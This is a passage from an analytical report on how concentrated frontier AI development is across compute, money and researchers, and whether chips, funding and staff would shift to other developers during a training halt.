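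Twelve developers made the 33 frontier models counted here. OpenAI made eight, Google DeepMind six and Anthropic five, which together make up 58% of the total. Meta, Mistral, xAI, Z.ai and Inflection made two each, and ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia and the Saudi oil company Aramco made one each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a standard measure of concentration, is about 1,370 for these shares, roughly the same as for seven developers with equal shares.

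That list stops at mid-2025. Epoch AI has since put Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which raises the number of developers to at least 13. These counts are approximate because many companies publish nothing about their training runs, so Epoch AI often infers the compute from a model's benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Another 22 models might belong on the list.

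Only three models have training compute estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, trained two of them, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶, the largest known training run. The third is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at perhaps 1.5 × 10²⁶, though Epoch AI thinks it may have taken as little as 5 × 10²⁵. The count includes no models from OpenAI or Google and is probably incomplete, since Epoch AI has little data on closed models released since early 2025 and gives no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5. In May 2025, it projected around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one.

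Training compute is also an unreliable measure of who is close to the frontier. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released V4 Pro in April 2026. Epoch AI estimates that it took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, just under the European line of 10²⁵, yet it scores 149.7 on the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier, scores 150.0 and took perhaps seven times as much compute. A halt on training runs above the European line would have covered Aramco's model but not V4 Pro.

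### Record scores

The ECI measures more directly who advances the frontier. GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI reports that from then until June 2026, 17 models took the top spot in turn, holding it for a median of about seven weeks.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took turns holding the top score on the index. Five OpenAI models (GPT-4, o1-mini, o1, o3-pro and GPT-5) held it for a total of 665 days, more than half the time between March 2023 and June 2026. Anthropic led for part of 2024, and Google DeepMind led for about three weeks in spring 2025 and another three that November. Epoch AI also finds that every model to lead the index since 2023 came from the United States.

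The same companies have held the top scores since then. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In November, the two highest scorers were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra*.

The seven-week figure makes the top look more contested than it is, because a company often beats its own record. On Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI held the record from April to November 2025 with four successive models: o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. If OpenAI had stopped after o3 and everyone else had released exactly what they did, the record would probably have barely moved for seven months, until Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro. People who say that one company's halt would change nothing usually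 have a lead of about two months in mind. But OpenAI's staff and customers would have gone elsewhere during those seven months, which might have sped up its rivals.

The margins are often tiny. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new record, and in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 0.3 points below GPT-5.5 Pro. The uncertainty on each score was several points wide, so it seems fairer to treat the two as level than to call one the leader.

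xAI carried out the two largest known training runs, but none of its models had led the index by June 2026. Its Grok 4.3 Beta scored 148.9 in April 2026, below models that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai released the same month. Meta's Muse Spark came closer to the lead, scoring 154.6 when the record was 157.9.

### One index for every layer of the industry

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Akimitsu (2026), an economist at the State University of New York, calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, for each layer of the AI industry, from the models people use down to the metals in the chips. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which makes the results easier to compare.

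| What Akimitsu counts | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier-model releases, by developer (2025) | about 490 | 20 |
| Use of models on one platform (July 2026) | about 1,150 | 9 |
| Cloud infrastructure (2025) | 1,410 | 7 |
| Chip-design software | 2,030 | 5 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | about 10,000 | 1 |

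American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is calculated from firms' market shares, is above 1,800. Model releases, model use and cloud services all fall below that. Akimitsu concludes that the public debate about concentration in AI is mostly about the industry's least concentrated layer.

That may be right for antitrust, but the two figures for models are a poor guide to who advances the frontier. The release index gives every frontier model equal weight, and Epoch AI's sample has 164 of them for 2025 alone, 79 from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones. A model that matched last year's best counts as much as GPT-5, so the index value of 490 shows only that many organisations can build a respectable model.

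The usage index has a different flaw, which is that it covers only OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to models from many companies. The biggest provider had 19% of the traffic there on 20 July 2026, and Chinese developers together had about 66%. Akimitsu warns that this is a snapshot of one platform. It misses everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. By Epoch AI's estimate, China's six leading AI firms together earn only about 10% of what those two earn from AI. The HHI based on the revenue of these eight companies alone is at least 4,100. That is too high for the industry as a whole because it leaves out Google and Meta, but the usage index's 1,150 is surely too low.

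When calculated by developers' nationality instead of by company, Akimitsu's HHI for frontier developers rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, although the 2026 figure rests on only 23 models from a partial year. The field has many developers, but nearly all of them are in two countries. A halt by one government could therefore stop a large share of the field, though never all of it.

The bottom rows of the table show bottlenecks that Carlsmith thinks governments could use to enforce a halt. TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, and ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. These rows have little to do with how many developers would keep training during a halt.

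### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates how much compute the largest developers use for research, training and *inference* (running finished models for customers). Developers rarely disclose what chips they have, so Epoch AI works from electrical power, cloud bills and press reports, and runs simulations to find a range for each company. So far it has covered only American developers. The table gives its medians for December 2025 with 90% ranges, and two HHI values calculated from these estimates.

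| Developer | Compute in H100e (90% range) | Share of the five | Share squared | Share of world | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 (1,251,000–2,185,000) | 28.4% | 809 | 10.9% | 119 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 (1,008,000–2,549,000) | 25.8% | 668 | 9.9% | 98 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 (842,000–1,717,000) | 19.4% | 377 | 7.4% | 55 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 (606,000–1,638,000) | 16.3% | 264 | 6.2% | 39 |
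| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 (551,000–700,000) | 10.0% | 101 | 3.8% | 15 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | about 2,220 | 38% | about 325 |

The world total of 16 million H100e comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Manufacturers had sold chips totaling about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install, and the 16 million figure assumes a three-month delay. With a six-month delay, only about 12 million would have been running, and the five would have used about half of them. The 325 figure is a lower bound because it treats everyone else as tiny.

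The same five companies look like a tight oligopoly or like minor players, depending on where the market boundary is drawn. An HHI of 2,220 means the field is as concentrated as one with four or five equal firms, while an HHI of 325 is equivalent to about 31. By Akimitsu's rule, a concentration index is informative when the boundary falls where substitution is hard. The choice here therefore depends on whether the other 62% of the world's compute could do what the five companies do with theirs.

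Much of the rest of the world's computing power could not be switched to frontier training quickly. Those chips run smaller developers' models, open-weight models, image and video generators, and Instagram's recommendation systems. Many could train a frontier model if somebody collected them in one place, wired them together and had a team that knew what to do. For the first months of a halt, 2,220 is the better guide because it describes the companies doing the work now. As a halt goes on and owners find new uses for their chips, more of those chips should be counted, and 325 becomes more relevant as an outer limit on how replaceable the leaders' compute is.

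The HHI of the five is less informative than it seems, however, because 2,220 is close to the lowest possible value, the 2,000 that five equal companies would score. The index also changes fairly little with the compute estimate for Google DeepMind, the least certain of the five. It stays between about 2,220 and 2,450 across the full range of that estimate, with the others held at their medians.

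The plain shares are more useful for judging a halt. If OpenAI alone stopped, 28% of the five companies' compute would no longer be used for frontier models, compared with 10% if SpaceXAI alone stopped. Neither is a large part of the whole. A US-wide halt would stop all five, which would remove all the compute counted in the first column.

Even those shares overstate how much compute a halt to training would stop. According to Epoch AI, about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers, and that work could continue. The research half would be roughly 870,000 H100e. The estimates leave out the chips on which Microsoft and others run the leaders' models for their own cloud customers. Including them might add about 25% for both OpenAI and Anthropic, but these chips also serve customers and have little bearing on research.

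### Who owns the chips

Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little compute and rent it from cloud companies, as in Anthropic's arrangement with SpaceX.

Google owns about 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of that is in its own TPUs. Google DeepMind gets only part of it, because about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business and DeepMind shares the rest with advertising and search. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, more than OpenAI rented, but in mid-2025 outsiders thought that about half of it ran recommendation systems.

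The companies that own AI chips could decide who uses them after a halt. OpenAI rents its computing power, so if it stopped training, it would have no chips to sell. The companies that supply its data centres would have idle capacity and would choose the next customer. Two of the five biggest chip owners, Google and Meta, also have frontier laboratories.

Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, or about a million H100 equivalents. That is less than Anthropic uses by itself, and the share has been falling. The figure omits chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips smuggled past American export controls. The researchers Grunewald and Fist estimate, with great uncertainty, that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips into China in 2024. Even several times that number would be small next to the millions that American cloud companies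 have.

The companies most often named as replacements for the American leaders would have to share a stock of chips smaller than the one each of the top three American laboratories used at the end of 2025. To do the same amount of research, they would need to rent more chips abroad or make more at home. This is probably the strongest evidence that a US-wide halt would slow the field.

### The largest clusters

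A developer needs many chips in one place to do the biggest training runs. Epoch AI tracks more than 500 large clusters. The largest known data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost around $35 billion. xAI's two Colossus data centres in Memphis together had the computing power of about 550,000 H100s at the end of 2025, and the company was aiming for the equivalent of about 1.4 million at the second one alone.

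Far smaller clusters can still train a large model. At the 25% utilisation assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 47 days on 100,000 H100s and about a week at New Carlisle. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on how far countries can build their own frontier AI. That is out of reach for most start-ups and universities, but not for a large technology company or a determined government.

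Followers can wait longer for a training run to finish, so a shortage of giant clusters would hurt them less on any one run than on the experiments around it. The leaders spend most of their research compute on those experiments, many of which can run at the same time on separate clusters. Total compute is therefore a better measure of how much research a company can do than the size of its largest cluster.

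Rising training costs put newcomers at a disadvantage. The cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold per year since 2020, and the same paper gives projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027.

### Money

Epoch AI estimated in May that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Most of it comes from the big cloud companies, which have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year and now put most of their operating profits into it. They build for many customers, so their spending is hard to divide between the leading AI developers and those behind them.

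OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple what it spent the previous year. Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of close to $40 billion by the third quarter.

The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its sale of shares gives the best view of a leader's finances. On 30 June the company had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments, only about $10 billion less than the total it had ever raised, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). Fried puts its commitments to buy computing at $637 billion, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's section-by-section review, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), puts them at roughly $800 billion. Either figure is several times what Anthropic holds, and it owes minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. A halt would not release it from those contracts,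 so a halted leader would have a strong reason to sublet what it cannot use.

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in a $65 billion funding round that spring, putting it above OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Funding looks even more concentrated than compute. Two companies, almost certainly OpenAI and Anthropic, control 80% of private AI funding, according to MarketScale's account of the 2026 *Forbes* list of leading AI companies. An even split between them would add 3,200 points to the HHI, and an uneven split would add more. But the list leaves out public companies such as Google and Meta, which can pay for frontier training out of profits, so private funding understates how many organisations could afford to continue.

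The followers have much less money. Six leading Chinese firms earn about a tenth of the two American leaders' revenue, which would be roughly $10 billion a year based on the August figures. Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in the period that Denain and Wu studied, and Anthropic has about 600 times that much in cash.

Frontier companies also depend on each other, which these totals don't show. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, companies that also invest in Anthropic, supply it and compete with it. If Anthropic stopped, Google would lose both a customer and a competitor.

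### Staff and researchers

Headcounts are the weakest part of the evidence. Anthropic had roughly 5,000 employees in June 2026, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, a short news item that gives no source for the number. Revenue figures offer a rough check. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second, so the two quarters together brought in about $28 billion. A chart in Fried's article divides the last twelve months' revenue by the latest reported headcount to get $6.6 million per employee. Together, these figures imply at least 4,300 employees, and including revenue from the two earlier quarters would raise the estimate somewhat, so 5,000 is about right.

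This is hard to compare with other companies because, as Epoch AI warns, the staff counts it collects from company statements and press reports are not directly comparable. OpenAI's total includes lawyers, salespeople and support staff, while Google employs people in those roles outside Google DeepMind. Companies also differ in what they outsource. Epoch AI's company database has no figures for Alibaba yet because too little information is available.

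The number of research staff would matter most for a halt, since they invent and test new methods. Epoch AI counts full-time employees of every kind, so its data cannot show what share of the field's best researchers work for the leaders. Claims that the leaders employ nearly all of the top talent, or that plenty of it is elsewhere, rely on impressions. The way companies recruit suggests they think such people are scarce. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages and hand-delivered soup to some of them.

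Headcount can be a poor predictor of which AI developers will succeed. Late in 2023 OpenAI had 770 employees, Anthropic had 300 and Cohere, a Canadian developer, had 275, according to The Information. But Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion and Cohere $435 million. Anthropic went on to lead the field and now has perhaps 17 times as many employees as it had then. Money seems to have mattered more than the number of staff, though two companies are a small sample, and Anthropic may have raised more because investors thought its researchers were better.

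### Whether concentration is rising

Compute is becoming more concentrated by most measures. The five biggest owners had 63% of the world's total at the start of 2024 and 71% by the end of 2025. Over the same two years, OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold from around 100,000 H100 equivalents. In 2025 it roughly quadrupled, while the world's stock tripled.

OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they start at 20%, and their compute keeps quadrupling every year while the world's triples, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive. The trend covers only a few years, and the two companies could not keep growing faster than the whole industry once they used most of its chips. They would then have to wait for factories to produce more,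 or spend sums that only an economic transformation could support.

The two companies' combined annualised revenue rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $105 billion in August 2026, according to Epoch AI. This money pays for more chips.

Other measures have stayed flat or gone the other way. Akimitsu's index of releases by developer has remained near 500. Epoch AI finds that compute has become slightly less concentrated in the largest training runs, because the number of notable models has grown by about 20% a year since 2010, while the number that used at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run has grown by only 11%. The number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP grew from one in March 2023 to 33 by mid-2025, so a halt with a fixed threshold would cover more and more developers who are far from the frontier. Leads at the top have become shorter since GPT-4 went unmatched for a year,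 and the leaders are drawing level. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

The two trends have opposite effects on a halt. As the leaders become more equal, one of them stopping alone matters less, because another has similar resources. As their combined share grows, all of them stopping together removes more of the field's work, but also leaves more chips idle. If OpenAI and Anthropic came to use 80% of the world's compute, a halt covering both would free most of it for whoever was allowed to rent it.

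## Whether chips, money and researchers would move to developers still training

Resources move from halted developers to those still training in steps, and some are lost at each step. For chips, the halted developer has to stop needing them, and the developer or cloud company that owns them has to be free to rent them out. The new tenant has to be outside the halt, able to pay, and able to get useful work out of those particular chips. It also has to use them to build frontier models, because using cheap second-hand capacity to serve more customers does not advance the frontier.

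Suppose a halt bound only OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent virtually all their compute. OpenAI used roughly 870,000 H100e for research at the end of 2025. Anthropic seems to devote a larger share of its compute to research. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn 2026) reports that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026 and $2.4 billion on serving customers, so research took about 80% of the combined total. Applying that share to Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e gives about 950,000. The halt could free at most about 1.8 million H100e, close to twice what all Chinese companies own.

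Much less would reach the developers still training. If the halted companies kept half the chips for customers and safety research, and half of the rest went to frontier work elsewhere, those developers would gain about 450,000 H100e. Both fractions are illustrative guesses. SpaceXAI, which had a little over 600,000 H100e, would have about 70% more compute if it got all 450,000, and its research would speed up by about 30% under the square-root rule behind Parrack's estimate. If the halt covered only final training runs, it would free hardly any chips, because those runs were a small part of research spending.

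### The Colossus rental

SpaceX's lease of data centre capacity to Anthropic is the best evidence that compute can change hands quickly. SpaceX's AI unit had used Colossus 1, one of the world's largest clusters, to develop the Grok models. The data centre holds about 230,000 Nvidia chips, equivalent to roughly 280,000 H100s. In May 2026 SpaceX leased all of it and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a direct competitor, and the handover of Colossus 1 took about two months. Anthropic's fee is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower rate while capacity ramped up in May and June, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison 2026).

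Anthropic kept adding SpaceX capacity until October, and its monthly bill will reach about $3.1 billion when SpaceX completes delivery this December, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic要跑？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Google began renting 110,000 SpaceX chips in October for $920 million a month. Reflection AI, a much smaller developer founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, will pay $150 million a month through 2029, according to Constantin's *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (2026). SpaceX also held talks with Microsoft over the summer, according to The Information's *How SpaceX's AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*.

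Apart from Reflection's, all of this capacity went to companies that were already ahead of SpaceX or richer than almost everyone. In a halt, capacity would have to go to followers instead, and they would have to be able to afford it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Google's rented chips at around 280,000 H100e, so Google pays about $4.50 per H100e-hour ($920 million a month ÷ 280,000 ÷ 730 hours). Multi-year contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 in August 2025. The $216 million that Z.ai spent on research compute would rent about 5,500 H100e for a year at Google's price. At $1.30 it would rent about 19,000, which is only 2% of what OpenAI's research used.

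High rents suggest that someone would soon use any idle chips, possibly their owner. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX makes more than half its money from these rentals and that Elon Musk has sidelined some of its own AI projects, such as the image generator Grok Imagine. If Anthropic and Google had to stop, the next best use of the chips would probably be SpaceX's own models. When rumours spread in November that Anthropic would leave in mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would happily take the compute back, though he expected Anthropic to want more.

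However, Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg account that SpaceX had struggled to use Colossus 1 for Grok because of delays in linking it to the company's other data centres and a mismatched set of chips. SpaceX kept the newer Colossus 2 for training Grok 5. So a halt would return some compute to SpaceX that it had already failed to use well.

### What would slow the chips down

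Contracts are the most obvious obstacle to moving chips to developers still training. Epoch AI cites five years as typical for cloud deals, and Anthropic's run from one year to twenty (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). A cloud company with such a contract loses nothing if the chips sit idle. The halted developer is paying for them, so it has a strong reason to use them, most easily by serving more customers with its existing models.

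The SpaceX agreements are much looser. After an initial period, either side can end them with 90 days' notice. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that Anthropic could leave one agreement by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. Its longer-term suppliers expect to be paid about $46 billion in the year to September 2027, and SpaceX would cost about $37 billion more. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be about $67 billion a year. If Anthropic halted, that revenue could cover the longer-term bills but not SpaceX's as well, so the SpaceX capacity would probably be the first to become available.

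Some of Anthropic's chips would also suit few other developers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chip made up about half (35% to 70%) of Anthropic's capacity by power at the end of 2025. Most developers write their software for Nvidia chips. Anthropic's system for spreading work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips took "years of significant investment to build", according to its prospectus. If Anthropic gave up the Amazon campus in Indiana, with its 700,000 Trainium2 chips, Amazon would be the natural user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes Amazon's internal laboratory as much less advanced than Google's or Meta's.

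Switching suppliers is expensive even for a company that knows how to use several kinds of chip. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's capacity would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, rebuilt software and slower service, equal to two and a half to four months' rent at the time. A rich company could absorb that cost, unlike a start-up.

Google would have the least trouble taking over a halted developer's chips. It designs the TPUs that it rents to Anthropic, and Google DeepMind already trains on them. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its cloud suppliers could put their own computing needs first, and Google could easily do so in a halt that covered Anthropic but not Google. These chips could move faster than any others, and they would go to a developer already at the frontier.

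### If the halt also binds the clouds

A rule that stopped Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta from training frontier models would still leave them free to rent chips to any developer it did not cover. The more developers the halt covered, the more chips would be available to rent and the fewer customers there would be, so rents would fall. The six leading Chinese firms, with combined revenue of about $10 billion a year, could in principle rent a great deal in that market. At $1.30 an hour for each H100e, $10 billion would rent about 880,000 H100e for a year, roughly what OpenAI's research used. The firms have other expenses, but price alone would not keep them out.

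The law might keep idle chips from reaching developers still training. American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, but those companies can still rent chips in data centres abroad. A government that halted its own leading developers but let its cloud companies rent the idle chips to Chinese developers would undo much of its own policy. It could ban rentals for frontier training, which would close most of the market because five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute. Chips held by smaller cloud companies, by foreign owners and in China would remain available.

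Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the most prominent American bill for a halt in March 2026. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, presents it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". The bill targets new data centres, so existing chips could carry on training. It would also ban exports of advanced American AI chips to countries without comparable laws. Such a halt would cause much less displacement than a ban on training, because it would free no capacity for followers and would restrict one of their sources of new chips.

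### Where the money would go

A halted developer would keep the money investors have already given it. Anthropic still has nearly all the money it has ever raised, so it could keep paying for staff and chips for years. Only new investment and customers' spending could move to developers still training.

Customers could leave quickly. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and Kahn notes that many can cut back or quit with little or no notice. They would have no reason to leave at the start of a halt, because the halted developers' models would still be the best available or close to it, but spending would gradually move to other developers as they caught up. If a tenth of Anthropic's revenue went to the six Chinese firms, their combined revenue would rise by about two thirds.

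Whether investors would follow is harder to say, and an argument by Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment according to Big Think's *Anton Leicht*, points both ways. He opposes a pause, comparing it to drawing again from the possible ways AI might have developed. He thinks the world got a better draw than average this time because developers have little unused compute waiting for them, several of them compete, and democracies control the chip supply chain. In his view, a pause would give up these advantages.

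A critic who favours a global halt objected that a pause is meant to buy time to improve the situation, so the image of a new draw misses the point. Leicht granted that this was fair and explained his reasoning. He thought existing models could probably keep running on existing hardware, but doubted that the financial and corporate structure behind them would survive such a shock to a market built on constant expansion. He expected developers to be hurt substantially, some compute to move to other uses, and work within the current approach to slow a lot. But he thought people would keep pursuing advanced AI because everyone now knows it is feasible. Many motivated people would look for other routes, which a pause movement might not notice and which might depend less on the multinational chip supply chain.

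The critic's answers are mostly about politics. The critic thinks the national security establishment would oppose a halt by the United States alone, so the government would block it or negotiate an international one. The critic also thinks a movement strong enough to win a halt would probably win a substantial one, and considers the unused compute that builds up during a pause trivial next to the acceleration that will come when AI does research without humans. These answers do not address Leicht's prediction about finance.

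Leicht offers his prediction as a reason against a pause, but it mostly supports the view that a pause would slow progress. If he is right, a halt would free chips but also scare off the investors whose money followers would need to rent them. Progress by the current methods would then slow sharply. The field would regain its speed only if one of the other routes worked, and nobody knows how long that would take.

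Anthropic's contracts give some support to the financial part. Cape Fear Advisors counts $213.8 billion of Anthropic's planned capacity as conditional or terminable, often because the supplier has not yet arranged financing or facilities. Only $4.3 billion of that is due by September 2027. Lenders finance such projects based on the tenant's contract, so if a halt cast doubt on the tenant, many of those data centres might never open. Followers would then find cheap chips in the first year but face a shortage two or three years later.

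There is also evidence that investors would back replacements. They gave billions of dollars to Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, and to Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati founded in 2025, before either had sold anything. But they invested during a boom, when they could hope that every new laboratory would benefit. If a government ordered the halt, investors would wonder whether it would stop the replacement too, a concern they would not have if one cautious company had halted on its own.

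Investors have not yet had to choose whether to move money from developers that halt to those still training. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted only weeks. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in the same month that it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and the company was worth $965 billion a few months later. Its revenue was growing rapidly at the time, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the pledge. A strong release by a follower, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, can show that investors take that follower seriously, but not that they would fund it to replace the leaders.

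### Researchers and what they carry with them

A researcher can change jobs in weeks, but part of what makes a leading developer's researchers valuable is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by doing and do not write down. In AI it includes a sense of which small experiments will hold up at large scale, when to abandon a training run that has gone wrong, and how to keep tens of thousands of chips working when some fail every day. In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins reported that none of the laboratories he studied had managed to build a new kind of laser from published articles alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

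Researchers who leave do spread this knowledge. Anthropic is the best example. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, and about three years later, in early 2024, its Claude 3 Opus took the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Musk founded xAI in 2023 with researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere. It soon had more compute than almost anyone, but none of its models had led the index by June 2026. New laboratories can lose people too, as Thinking Machines did when two of its co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

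Meta's experience suggests that an established company can move faster. In 2025 it already had money and many chips, yet it never released Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest disclosed model of that year. It then hired researchers away from its rivals and, according to Epoch AI, spent $15 billion to bring in the chief executive of Scale AI, a data company. Within about a year, its Muse Spark model scored some three points below the record. The compute available to Meta's AI laboratory also roughly quadrupled during 2025, but Meta had achieved little with its chips before the hiring.

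These teams were all competing with leaders who kept advancing. A halt would stop the leaders, so a team of departing researchers would need less time to catch up. Companies could also lose far more people in a halt than through ordinary turnover, and the researchers most eager to keep building would be the most likely to leave. But a halted company with Anthropic's cash could keep paying everyone and would have safety work for them. Many researchers also own shares whose value depends on their employer.

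Contracts would hold back some researchers who wanted to leave. California, where most leading American developers are based, does not enforce agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor. Britain enforces them if the terms are reasonable, and Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some people there out of the industry for up to a year. Trade-secret law forbids departing staff to take documents or code, but it can do little about what they remember. Visas tie many foreign researchers to an employer, though a new sponsor can usually take them on.

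Security rules matter more for moves between countries. The United States already restricts what its citizens may do for advanced chip factories in China, and a government that halted its own AI companies could extend those restrictions to work on training models. Some Chinese researchers in America would go home, but American staff would be unlikely to follow in large numbers.

Know-how also belongs to teams more than to individuals. The people who clean the data, run the clusters and design the training rewards each hold part of it, so a follower that hires five top people gets only the parts those five hold. This hurts small laboratories most, because they cannot hire enough people to cover every part.

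### Which shortage would last longest

Chips would probably move fastest, as long as they stayed among American companies. SpaceX handed over Colossus 1 in about two months, and its agreements with Anthropic could free up much more computing capacity within half a year. Google could reassign its TPUs sooner. Individual researchers can move just as quickly, but the record of new laboratories suggests that they need one to three years to form a team that can match the leaders.

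If a leading developer halted, the American companies most likely to replace it would already have most of what they need. Google DeepMind would lack nothing. Meta would lack some know-how but could buy much of it. For Reflection or a newly founded laboratory, assembling a team would take longest, followed by raising money if Leicht is right about the markets.

Chinese developers have capable teams and customers in their home market, but they lack chips. Neither a 90-day notice nor more hiring would get them the chips left idle in Indiana or Memphis. In a US-wide halt, their compute would depend on how fast China can make chips, how many its companies can rent or smuggle, and whether the US government lets American cloud companies sell to them.

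## How much the followers' progress comes from the leaders

Developers that kept training during a halt would need knowledge as well as chips, money and staff. Much of what followers know about building strong models comes from the leaders, and they would lose some of that source if the leaders stopped. Followers learn from leaders in four ways: by distilling their models, by adopting methods they publish or leak, by using their models as research tools, and by seeing proof that a capability is within reach.

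### How the four channels work

Distillation mostly helps at the start of post-training. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate worked answers, which a follower can collect from a stronger model instead of paying experts to write them. The most useful answers include the *reasoning trace*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it replies. Developers then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts many tasks and training reinforces whatever led to success. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* explains that the model has to learn from its own attempts at this stage, so another model's answers are of little use. A stronger model can still help by writing the tasks or grading the attempts.

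Methods spread through papers, gossip and staff who change employers. Engineers can also work out from public information what a rival probably did. *Are open models catching up*, by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a recurring pattern in which one leader jumps ahead with a new kind of model and the others identify the key advance, reverse-engineer it and close the gap.

Followers also use the leaders' models for ordinary research work. Anthropic alleges in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that the Chinese company Alibaba used Claude to help build its model-development systems and advance its research on model architecture. Anthropic also alleges that Z.ai had Claude score and filter training data and write tasks and tests, and that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, used Claude to launch and monitor training runs.

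A follower can learn from a rival's result even if the rival reveals nothing else. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the idea that runners found a four-minute mile easier once somebody had run one. When OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers followed within months, some with several times less training compute. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

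### What a halt would close off

A halt on training would not close these channels all at once, because the leaders could go on selling the models they already had.

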